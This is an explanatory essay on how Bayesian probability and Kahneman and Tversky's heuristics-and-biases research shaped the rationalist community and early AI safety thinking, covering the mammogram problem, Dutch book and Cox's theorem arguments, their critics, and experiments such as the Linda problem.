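# Bayesian Reasoning, Cognitive-Bias Research and the Thinking Habits of the Early AI Safety Community

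## Where the rationalist community and its two main ideas came from

The rationalist community is a network of bloggers and readers that formed from 2006 on around two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by holding beliefs with different degrees of confidence, adjusting that confidence by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, and watching for the errors that psychologists have found in human judgment. The name does not refer to the older philosophical school of rationalism, whose members held that knowledge comes from reason more than from the senses. Many of the first people to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, came from this network or learned to argue in it.

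The rationalist community's thinking habits came from two bodies of thought. The community took its model of ideal reasoning from Bayesian probability, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, and its account of how people fall short of that ideal from experiments that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began around 1970. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, did more than anyone else to bring the two together for the community.

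### Two meanings of probability

Suppose a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Frequentists take this to mean that heads will come up in about half of a long run of tosses, so the probability describes a repeatable process. Bayesians take it to mean how strongly a person expects heads, given what that person knows. This degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, is called a credence.

The choice between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretations hardly matters for coins, but it matters a great deal for events that happen once. Nobody can rerun this century a thousand times and count how often a nuclear war occurs, so a frequentist has trouble giving any meaning to "a 10% chance of nuclear war this century". A Bayesian takes it to mean that the speaker expects a war about as strongly as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Nearly all the questions that early writers on AI risk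 wanted to answer were about unrepeatable events, which partly explains why the Bayesian interpretation appealed to them.

Credences are personal but not arbitrary. A person's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1, and they must change in an orderly way when the sky clouds over. Two people with different information can hold different credences without making a mistake. In *Everything*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) described thinking this way. He wrote that belief for him is not a matter of accepting or rejecting, so he changes his mind all the time, mostly by narrowing down the possibilities. He added that he doesn't always think in explicit probabilities, but often does when a question deserves care.

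### Bayes' theorem and the mammogram problem

The orderly way to change a credence is Bayes' theorem. Let H be the hypothesis in question and E the evidence. Then

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence E. P(H|E), the probability of H given E, is the posterior, the credence after the evidence. The numerator covers the cases in which H is true and E turns up. The denominator covers all the cases in which E turns up, whether or not H is true. It is the sum of the numerator and P(E|not H) × P(not H), the matching product for the cases in which H is false. The posterior is therefore the share of the E cases in which H is also true.

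The community taught Bayes' theorem with a medical problem. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, a web page from 2003, opens with it. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman in this group has a positive result, how likely is it that she has cancer?

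Among 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, about 950 also test positive. So about 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them, or about 7.8%, have cancer. In the studies that Yudkowsky cites, most doctors put the figure between 70% and 80%, and only around 15% got it right. When researchers stated the problem in counts of women, as here, the share who got it right rose to 46%. The doctors who got it wrong had mostly mistaken the chance of a positive test given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive test. They ignored the prior, which is the small chance that a woman had cancer before her test result was known.

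Doing the same calculation in odds shows how much the evidence changes the estimate. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely from a woman with cancer as from a healthy one. Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 8.3 to 99, which is again a probability of 7.8%. A test that came back positive for 80% of both groups would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probability at 1%. A test that also detected 80% of cancers but gave a false alarm for only one healthy woman in a million would raise it to 99.988%. On this account, evidence is strong when it would rarely turn up if the hypothesis were false.

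A frequentist would also get 7.8%, because every number in the calculation comes from counting patients. Bayesianism is the much broader view that rational belief on any subject consists of credences that obey the laws of probability and change according to Bayes' theorem. The mammogram problem is an easy introduction to that view because it supplies the prior. In a mock question-and-answer on the same page, Yudkowsky joked that the answer to where priors come from is "Never ask that question." His serious answer was that priors are right or wrong like any other estimate, and that one can check them against reality. This is plainly true for cancer rates, but it is much harder to see how to check a prior about a machine that nobody has built, and a good part of the later dispute over AI probabilities is about this difficulty.

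An old puzzle shows the attitude that went with the mathematics. A mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Two-child families come in four equally likely kinds, by the sex of the elder and the younger. Ruling out two girls leaves three, which suggests an answer of 1/3. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls answering 1/2. He reasoned that a mother of a boy and a girl could just as well have mentioned the girl, so only half of such mothers would mention the boy, whereas a mother of two boys making this kind of remark would have to mention a boy. Someone objected that the probability of her choosing one remark over the other was too subjective to use. Yudkowsky replied that leaving the number out just means setting it to 1 without admitting it. The story is a little unfair to frequentists, who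 can also model how a speaker chooses her words, but the community's writing returns throughout to its lesson that people always assume some number, so it is better to state it.

### What Kahneman and Tversky claimed

Kahneman and Tversky held that people judge uncertain things by mental shortcuts, or heuristics. For example, someone may estimate how common a thing is by how easily instances come to mind. These shortcuts usually work well, but when they fail, most people, including trained professionals, err in the same direction, and experimenters can produce the error on purpose. Psychologists call such a systematic error a bias, and the research program is called heuristics and biases. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, described it as the experimental psychology of "reproducible errors of human judgment". The experimenters generally used probability theory to determine the right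 answers, so Bayesian reasoning and bias research were already connected when Yudkowsky encountered them. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he remembers the bias researchers "holding up Bayes as the gold standard", and his 2003 page recommends their collected papers right after the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a forceful modern advocate of Bayesian probability.

### From mailing lists to institutions

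The community's early members found each other some years before the blogs existed. In the late 1990s, members of an email list for Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, discussed molecular machines and freezing the dead for later revival. An early participant, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembers Yudkowsky arguing there that most people cannot think coherently about technologies several "shock levels" beyond the ones they know. He started a separate list for the most shocking material and called it SL4, for Shock Level 4. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000, and the founding of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to July that year. The main topic on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the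 full range of human mental abilities, would be safe by default, and Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous.

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky often complained that others in the discussions could not think in ways he found obviously rational. By this account, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and largely withdrew to work on AI by himself. The early participant recalls exasperating Yudkowsky with attempts at basic Bayesian reasoning, which led him to write the 2003 guide. The participant was recalling this some two decades later, but it fits the LessWrong account well enough.

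On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing, to SL4 and several other mailing lists. One chapter introduced the bias research and applied it to judgments about disasters. The other was meant as the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his term for an AI that would be safe and beneficial. He advised anyone planning to read both to start with the bias chapter. The 2003 page on Bayes' theorem is marked as last updated the same day, and its reading list links to the bias chapter.

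Overcoming Bias opened that November. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from the blog's first week, lists the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among its founders, and links it to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. The blog's founding statement listed overconfidence, wishful thinking, and people's tendency to believe they have already corrected for their biases when they have not. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but its *About* page credits most of the posts to Hanson and Yudkowsky.

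From August 2007 to May 2009 Yudkowsky posted every day, partly to find out whether a daily deadline would make him write faster, which it did. The essays he wrote between 2006 and 2009 are known as the Sequences. They cover subjects from probability and biases through evolution and quantum physics to ethics, and they rely heavily on one another. The later book edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, contains 333 of them. In UnHerd, the journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about the rationalists, called the Sequences the community's founding text. In February 2009 they became the initial material for LessWrong, a site where anyone could post and readers voted on posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

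LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, after which its regulars scattered. Some went into organizations, and others, the critic Sheon Han (2024) recounts in *Rat Traps*, moved to their own blogs, of which Scott Alexander's is the best known. One organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), split off from MIRI in 2012 to run reasoning workshops. Yudkowsky later said he had wrongly treated the theory, rather than learning to practise it, as the hard part, and he looked to CFAR to correct the mistake. The community also overlapped more and more with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. *Read the Sequences*, a post on that movement's forum, reports that many people who do valuable work in it first came across the Sequences or Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction. Some believers drifted away, including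 the early SL4 participant, who moved to Berkeley, was surprised at how badly many rationalists reasoned, and joined the people who came to call themselves postrationalists.

### Why Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning first

Yudkowsky had set out to build an AI. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he describes his younger self, around 2001, as a collector of clever techniques who saw Bayes' theorem as one handy tool among others. The bias experiments then showed him that the informal good sense he had picked up from scientists such as Richard Feynman was not enough. But Jaynes's textbook, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, changed what he was looking for. Jaynes treated the rules of probability as laws. He reached the same answer by several routes, and where other people had reached a different one, he tracked down the illegitimate step.

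Yudkowsky decided that the design of a safe AI had to meet that standard. He would have to understand the problem so well that he could see why nothing else would work. A plan that sounded good and had no flaw he could see was not enough, since he might be missing a flaw out of ignorance. None of his earlier theories came close, and he threw them all out. His decision was a leap, because Jaynes could use the axioms and theorems of probability theory to show that there was one right answer, while Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of safe AI and no guarantee that one existed. But the decision explains why he spent years on the theory of ideal belief when he wanted to write software.

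Yudkowsky explained why he wrote for the public in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He argued that some causes need a little more rationality than usual before people can see the case for them, and that MIRI's was an extreme example. After years of "bogging down", he had given up on the direct approach and turned to "creating rationalists". In 2011 he said more bluntly that AI research would never win support against a charity for adorable sick kittens unless the audience knew, among other things, that human sympathy barely grows with the number of lives at stake. A further purpose, according to LessWrong, was to train people who could one day do the research themselves.

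The Sequences were thus partly a recruiting effort, and Yudkowsky may have taught whatever style of reasoning would lead people to his conclusion. He was open about the aim. In the same 2009 essay, he asked people with a cause to keep quiet about it while they taught rationality, and he accepted that many of the new rationalists would work on something else. The order of events is a stronger reason for suspicion. If the early SL4 participant remembers it correctly, Yudkowsky was already arguing that AGI was dangerous by default before he took up Bayes and the bias research in earnest. He would therefore have already reached his conclusion when he chose the lessons, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

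Readers of the Sequences and related blogs brought several habits into AI safety. They put numbers on their beliefs, including p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They check their calibration, or whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They distrust intuition, and before trusting a detailed argument about a case they ask how similar cases turned out. In a dispute they try to answer the strongest version of the other side's argument they can construct, which they call steelmanning. Many of them also came to picture advanced AI as the theory's ideal reasoner, a machine with flawless credences that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

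## Why Bayesian probability was taken as the standard of good reasoning

The rationalist community took Bayesianism as the standard for all reasoning, including reasoning without numbers, whereas many people who use Bayes' theorem for medical tests see it only as a useful formula. Two mathematical arguments did the most to persuade the community's members. The Dutch book argument shows that people whose credences break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose them money. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from a few modest demands on any system of degrees of belief.

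### Dutch books

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't. This person would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker could sell this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could instead buy the two tickets from this person for 80 cents and collect $1. The person can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and others after him, proved that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone if and only if that person's credences violate the laws of probability.

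A similar trick works against people who change their credences in some way other than by Bayes' theorem. Say that a person gives 0.5 to a cloudy morning and 0.4 to a cloudy morning followed by rain. When the clouds appear, the credence in rain should become 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, but the bookmaker knows that this person will only go up to 0.6. The night before, the bookmaker sells three tickets at prices the person thinks fair:

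- $1 if there are both clouds and rain, for 40 cents
- 80 cents if there are no clouds, for 40 cents
- 20 cents if there are clouds, for 10 cents

The tickets cost 90 cents in all. If the morning is clear, the buyer collects 80 cents on the second ticket and nothing on the others. If it is cloudy, the buyer collects 20 cents on the third ticket and sells the first back to the bookmaker for 60 cents, which now seems a fair price. Either way, the buyer gets back 80 cents and loses 10.

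This is a good argument for consistency, but consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that the moon is made of cheese, and 1% sure that it isn't, is safe from every Dutch book. The argument also assumes that people have one price for each ticket at which they are equally willing to buy or sell, and real people often don't. A cautious person might buy a rain ticket for at most 30 cents and sell one for no less than 80, and might buy a no-rain ticket for at most 20 cents and sell one for no less than 70. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from those prices, yet this person has no single credence in rain.

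### Cox's theorem and Jaynes's robot

The physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that needs no bookmaker. His proof had gaps, which later mathematicians filled by spelling out assumptions he had left implicit. The computer scientist Kevin Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, gives a repaired version. It makes five assumptions about how plausible a statement is, given some body of information:

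- Plausibility is a single real number, and a higher number means more plausible.
- Plausibility respects ordinary logic. Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, and a statement that is true by logic alone has the highest possible value.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and it never rises when A becomes more plausible.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A would be if B were true. It varies continuously with both, and it rises when either rises.
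- The system can handle three statements with practically any combination of plausibilities, so there are no ranges of forbidden values.

Any system that meets these demands is probability theory, perhaps on a different scale. One can always convert its numbers into numbers p between 0 and 1 such that

p(A and B) = p(B) × p(A|B)

p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

Bayes' theorem follows in one step, by writing p(A and B) both ways round and dividing.

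The multiplication comes from the fact that "A and (B and C)" means the same as "(A and B) and C", so a reasoner must get the same plausibility from either grouping. If F is the rule that combines two plausibilities, then F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The mathematician János Aczél proved that a continuous, increasing rule with this property must be multiplication on some suitable scale. A similar argument about "not" produces the second law. The proof does not rely on bets or long runs of events. Van Horn sees this as an answer to frequentists who ask why rules for counting events should apply to degrees of belief.

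Yudkowsky learned the importance of Bayes' theorem from Jaynes, who built an approach to statistics on it. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) opens with a policeman who sees a masked man climb out of the broken window of a jewellery shop, carrying a bag of jewels. The policeman at once concludes that the man is dishonest. This doesn't follow logically, since the man might be the owner, coming home from a masquerade without his key. To find the rules that make the conclusion reasonable, Jaynes asks readers to imagine designing a robot's brain. The robot must represent plausibility by real numbers, roughly agree with common sense, and be consistent. Consistency means reaching the same answer by every valid route, using all the relevant evidence, and treating equal states of knowledge equally.

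Jaynes derived the laws of probability from these requirements, much as Cox had. He called these laws "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference (i.e. plausible reasoning) of any kind". In his view, probability theory extends ordinary logic, which deals only with what is certainly true or false, to cover everything in between. Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) had already argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases.

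Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, a book about designing a robot that reasons perfectly, had an obvious appeal for Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI. He read it closely enough to find a mistake on page 158, and Van Horn's *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory* credits him with the find in November 2003. Readers of the Sequences picked up the same enthusiasm. A blogger's summary, *The fourth book of rationality* (2018), contrasts the "unique and coherent laws" of Bayesian probability with the ad hoc tools of frequentist statisticians, and gives this contrast as the reason Bayesians think Cox's theorem is so important.

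The computer scientist Joseph Halpern disputed the assumption about forbidden values. He showed by counterexample that the theorem can fail without it, and objected that no system with a finite number of statements can satisfy it. Van Horn answered that a logic should work for any subject, and that a single statement can have any of a continuous range of plausibilities as the information varies. For example, if a point lies on the edge of a right triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side grows smoothly with the triangle's height. Members of a LessWrong reading group, in *Book Club Update, Chapter 2 of Probability Theory*, found this a powerful answer. It does seem to meet Halpern's objection, at least for anyone who wants a general theory.

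### One number, and which number

The assumption that plausibility is a single number is harder to defend. Someone who has watched a coin land a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about the coin might both have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The statistician Glenn Shafer therefore proposed using two numbers, one for how strongly a person believes a statement and one for how strongly they doubt it. Both can be low when there is little evidence.

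Shafer gave the example of life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it might assign equal probabilities to life and no life, which gives life 1/2. But if the options are life, planets without life, and no planets, equal probabilities give life 1/3. Van Horn replies that the two lists reflect different knowledge, because the longer one includes the assumption that life needs planets. This reply defends Bayesians against the charge of inconsistency, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose a probability, since most people already know that life needs planets and would still hesitate between the two lists.

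David Chapman, a former AI researcher and persistent critic of the rationalists, makes a similar complaint in *Probability theory does not extend logic*. He points out that someone may be able to say that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8 but have no grounds for being more exact. But he concedes that the rival systems seem to have few if any successful applications, and that in practice Cox was probably right.

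Van Horn (2017) later did without the assumption in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*. He requires that a statement's plausibility stay the same when someone rewords it in a logically equivalent way, defines a new symbol, or adds irrelevant information. He also requires that if A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A is less plausible than B. From these four requirements he proves that the plausibility of A must match a single number, the share of logically possible cases in which A is true.

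However, this result gives every possible case the same weight. Ten tosses of a coin that may be bent have 1,024 possible sequences. After nine heads, only two remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, so the chance of a tenth head is still 1/2 and the reasoner has learned nothing about the tenth toss from the first nine. To learn from them, the reasoner has to add statements that connect the tosses, such as how the coin might be bent, and choosing those statements is much like choosing a prior. Van Horn acknowledges that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent years trying to build a logic of probability, had explicitly rejected this equal weighting.

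The Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem leave the choice of prior entirely open. Evidence as strong as a positive mammogram moves someone who starts at 1% to about 8% and someone who starts at 50% to 89%, though both have followed the rules. Jaynes wanted to remove this freedom with the principle of maximum entropy. *Honesty in Inference*, a 2004 review of his book in American Scientist, explains the principle as choosing the probabilities that fit what one knows and otherwise leave one as uncertain as possible.

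The principle gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, but for an open-ended question, as with Sirius, somebody must first decide what the possibilities are. Van Horn admits that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance to agree on one. He argues that the problem can't be very serious in practice, because working scientists increasingly use Bayesian methods. But scientists can usually collect enough data that their priors hardly matter. People who disagree about an unprecedented event can't, so their priors may account for most of the disagreement.

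### Which logic probability extends

With the phrase "of any kind", Jaynes also claimed more than Cox had proved. Cox's theorem concerns propositional logic, which deals with how "and", "or" and "not" combine whole statements. Propositional logic treats "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as two indivisible units, each true or false, and cannot express that both are about Socrates. Predicate logic, the standard logic of mathematics, can express this because it has symbols for individual things, their properties and the relations between them. It also has two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists").

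Chapman's main argument is that probability theory extends only propositional logic. His example is the statement that every vertebrate has exactly one father:

∀x (V(x) → ∃y (F(y, x) ∧ ∀z (F(z, x) → z = y)))

Here V(x) means that x is a vertebrate, and F(y, x) means that y is the father of x. In words, every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 99% likely that Arthur is Edward's father, 99% likely that Harold is, and 1% likely that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. These results should lower our confidence in the general statement. Chapman holds that we can't use probability theory to work out how, because it doesn't cover reasoning from particular cases to a general rule.

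The calculation is easy once we use predicate logic to show that the general statement is false if Edward is a vertebrate with two different fathers. The chance that at least one of the three test results is misleading is at most 3%, so the general statement can't be more than 3% likely. Chapman is therefore too strict when he puts the whole problem outside probability theory. But the example supports his broader complaint that people rely heavily on logic without noticing and then credit the result to probability.

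Some LessWrong readers thought that quantifiers were unnecessary. In the comments on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's post about his 2017 theorem, one of them imagined a world of ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white. A reasoner can assign a prior to each of the roughly one million ways to colour the birds. The probability that all ravens are black is then the sum of the priors for the colourings in which they are. This works because in a finite world a statement about all ravens is only a series of statements about individual ravens joined by "and". Others replied that nobody had disputed such small, closed cases. One recalled that in Carnap's system, which allowed for infinitely many things, statements about all of them had probability zero. Another defence, *Probability Does Extend Logic*, attributes most of Chapman's criticism to notation and the ambiguity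 of English, and finds no problem in which probability gives a demonstrably wrong answer. That misses the point a little, since Chapman's complaint is mainly about what the theory can express.

In July 2017 Van Horn replied to Chapman in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*. He conceded Chapman's central point, that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and said he had thought this too obvious to mention. Jaynes, he wrote, was not versed in mathematical logic and had failed to say properly which logic he was extending. Van Horn's defence was that people use the two theories for different purposes. They use predicate logic to build a mathematical model of part of the world and work out its properties, and probability to reason about what is uncertain within it.

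This defends Jaynes's statistical methods, which always begin with a specified model, but not his claim to have found the rules for every kind of inference. Choosing a model is also a kind of inference, and often the hardest. Chapman later based a wider criticism of rationalism on this point.

### A law that nobody can follow

The ideal Bayesian must also know every logical consequence of its beliefs, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. For Jaynes, the subject's most primitive axiom is that two statements with the same truth value are equally plausible, even if proving that they share it takes "immense mathematical labor." Someone who hasn't tried dividing 1,000,003 might sensibly give a 20% probability that it is prime, but the ideal reasoner must say 100%, because the answer follows from arithmetic. Even propositional logic is too much for a real reasoner. The standard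 way to check whether two statements are equivalent is to go through every combination of true and false for their parts, and 300 parts have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers at MIRI later tried to describe good credences about unproved mathematics in a theory they called logical induction.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can reason as an ideal Bayesian, but he doesn't think this makes the ideal useless. His *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* compares it to the Carnot cycle, a theoretical engine that can't be built but sets a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine. Comparing a real engine with it shows where heat is escaping. He thinks Bayes' theorem is a law in this sense, and that a method works to the extent that it approximates Bayesian reasoning, whether or not the person using it has heard of Bayes. On the opposing view, Bayes' theorem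 is one tool among several, suited to only some problems. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* page adds that someone who uses the theorem all the time can still hold this view, if they don't treat it as the standard for judging other tools.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in response to a Twitter exchange in which Chapman had described rationality as a bag of tricks and asked whether a standard that nobody can reach is good to have. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a maze. Every maze with a way out has a shortest path, whether or not the people inside can find it. They may do best to keep their left hand on the wall, which gets them out without a map if walls connect the start to the exit. But if they know that this route is longer than the shortest path, they know they could do better, and might write a phone app that maps the maze. He allowed that it is sometimes more useful to view rationality as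 a set of tools, and that some people do mistake their current recipe for the ideal.

He was right that an unreachable standard can guide improvement. According to his law, no other way of updating has a higher expected score, where the score rewards giving high probability to the truth. But the expectation is calculated from the reasoner's own credences, so if those are badly wrong, another method can easily do better in the actual world. The maze comparison makes the Bayesian standard look more objective than it is, because the length of a path through a maze doesn't depend on what the walker believes.

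### The frequentist case on LessWrong

A frequentist attacked the law on LessWrong in a post titled *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*. The post argues that the comparison with Carnot's engine, which no engine can exceed in efficiency, holds only if no method beats the ideal Bayesian at the things people want from reasoning. People want to get closer to the truth as data accumulate, and they want their stated probabilities to match how often things happen. Some frequentist methods guarantee that match under very weak assumptions. Bayesians have no such guarantee, and they always expect their own probabilities to match, however bad their priors. If a program estimated a physical constant and its 95% ranges contained the true value in only 1% of tests on simulated data, an engineer would call this a bug, even if the ranges followed perfectly from some prior.

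The post also gives a historical example. In Jaynes's day many Bayesians opposed randomized experiments, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, because their theory gave no reason to randomize. Jaynes's own book has a section called "The folly of randomization". Most scientists and most rationalists now regard randomized trials as the most convincing evidence there is. So at least once, people opposed a method that works because they couldn't find a Bayesian justification for it.

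The best argument for Bayes, according to the post, comes from the complete class theorems, which the statistician Abraham Wald began. A method is unbeaten if no other method does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in some cases. Under certain conditions, every unbeaten method gives the same answers as Bayesian updating from some prior, either exactly or as closely as one likes. But nobody has to believe the prior, so frequentists can choose it for its good long-run performance. Being unbeaten is also a weak requirement. In many problems, a method that ignores the data and always answers "five" is unbeaten, because no other method can do better when the answer is five.

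In the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, two LessWrong members came closer to agreement. The frequentist said that Bayesians start with a theory of how to think, whereas frequentists take a method that someone can run and work out what it guarantees. He added that in machine learning, Bayesian methods need far more computation for the same or worse results. The other participant agreed that they work badly there, but objected that scientists constantly misread frequentist results as if they were Bayesian ones, and that a theory should help people choose better methods as well as describe the ones they have. In a joint statement, they agreed that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. They credited frequentism with describing methods people can run, but said that a theory is still needed that both does this and gives guidance. They still disagreed about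 whether Bayesianism would be the best theory even for a reasoner with unlimited computation.

A finite reasoner can learn something from the theorems, but less than the community's early writing suggests. If my credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2, at least one of them needs to change, but the theorems don't determine which. I could make them consistent by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.01 and 0.99, and the second pair may be much further from the truth.

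Someone who copies the ideal reasoner in only one respect may even do worse. In Yudkowsky's maze, for example, a person following the left-hand rule who once turns right, because that turn is on the shortest path, can end up circling a detached block of walls forever. Similarly, a careful Bayesian update from a badly chosen prior can be less accurate than a rough rule of thumb that has worked before. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that a reasoner who is only approximately Bayesian still breaks the conditions of the theorems, so their guarantees don't apply. Finding out whether explicit Bayesian reasoning improves people's judgment requires comparing their predictions with what happens.

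## Research on cognitive biases and the distrust of intuition

Theorems about an ideal reasoner give people little reason to change their habits if their ordinary judgment already works well. The rationalist community's evidence that it often doesn't came from the heuristics and biases program, and the community's writers repeatedly cite the same few experiments.

### The experiments

The best-known experiment concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't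 be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students had judged how well each description fitted Linda and given that as its probability.

They then tried hard to eliminate the mistake. They changed one option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% of students chose the feminist bank teller. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

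In another version, students bet real money on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. Of 125 players, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red. The same sequence without the first green was also an option, and it was more likely to win because it turns up every time the longer one does and sometimes when the longer one doesn't.

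The result that mattered most to people who think about the future came from a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations that year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

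Yudkowsky described the Linda problem and many other experiments in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, his chapter for Bostrom's 2008 book. Several concern anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at either a low number or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

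Availability is Kahneman and Tversky's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, students estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the newspapers' coverage.

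The planning fallacy is people's habit of expecting to finish things sooner than they do. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students near the end of a year-long thesis when they would hand it in, and when they would hand it in if everything went as badly as it could. On average they took 55 days, 22 days longer than they had expected and 7 days longer than their worst-case estimate. In a later study, only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of.

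In the last of these experiments, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and others argued that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly matters. Psychologists call this effect scope neglect.

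### How Yudkowsky applied them to extinction

Yudkowsky used these findings to undermine the usual reasons for not worrying about human extinction, such as the fact that nothing like it has ever happened. He compared this reasoning to that of people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible and refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidizes it. Nobody remembers an extinction, so the availability heuristic should lead people to underestimate the chance of one.

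People may also trust that somebody would see a disaster coming. On this point, Yudkowsky cited experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable. In one, based on a real lawsuit, a group learned what a city had known when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, and 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Another group also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent. Asking people to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. He concluded that people who find the past more predictable than it was will expect too few surprises from the future.

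Yudkowsky argued that the conjunction fallacy makes detailed reassurances misleading. Someone might say that a technology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, keep it from spreading until there is a defence, and then have a defence that works against every accident and attack. Each added condition makes the story more convincing even though it lowers the probability that the whole story is true. If seven independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is only about 48%, and people usually guess higher. But extinction could happen in any of several ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will occur.

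People who expect great benefits from a technology can overlook its dangers. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who learned that a technology had larger benefits also came to think it less risky, though they had learned nothing about the risks. They seemed to be judging both from one overall good or bad feeling. Yudkowsky had likewise expected more from AI than from any other technology and hadn't worried about it at all. He decided only after much more thought that the most powerful technologies were also the hardest to make safe.

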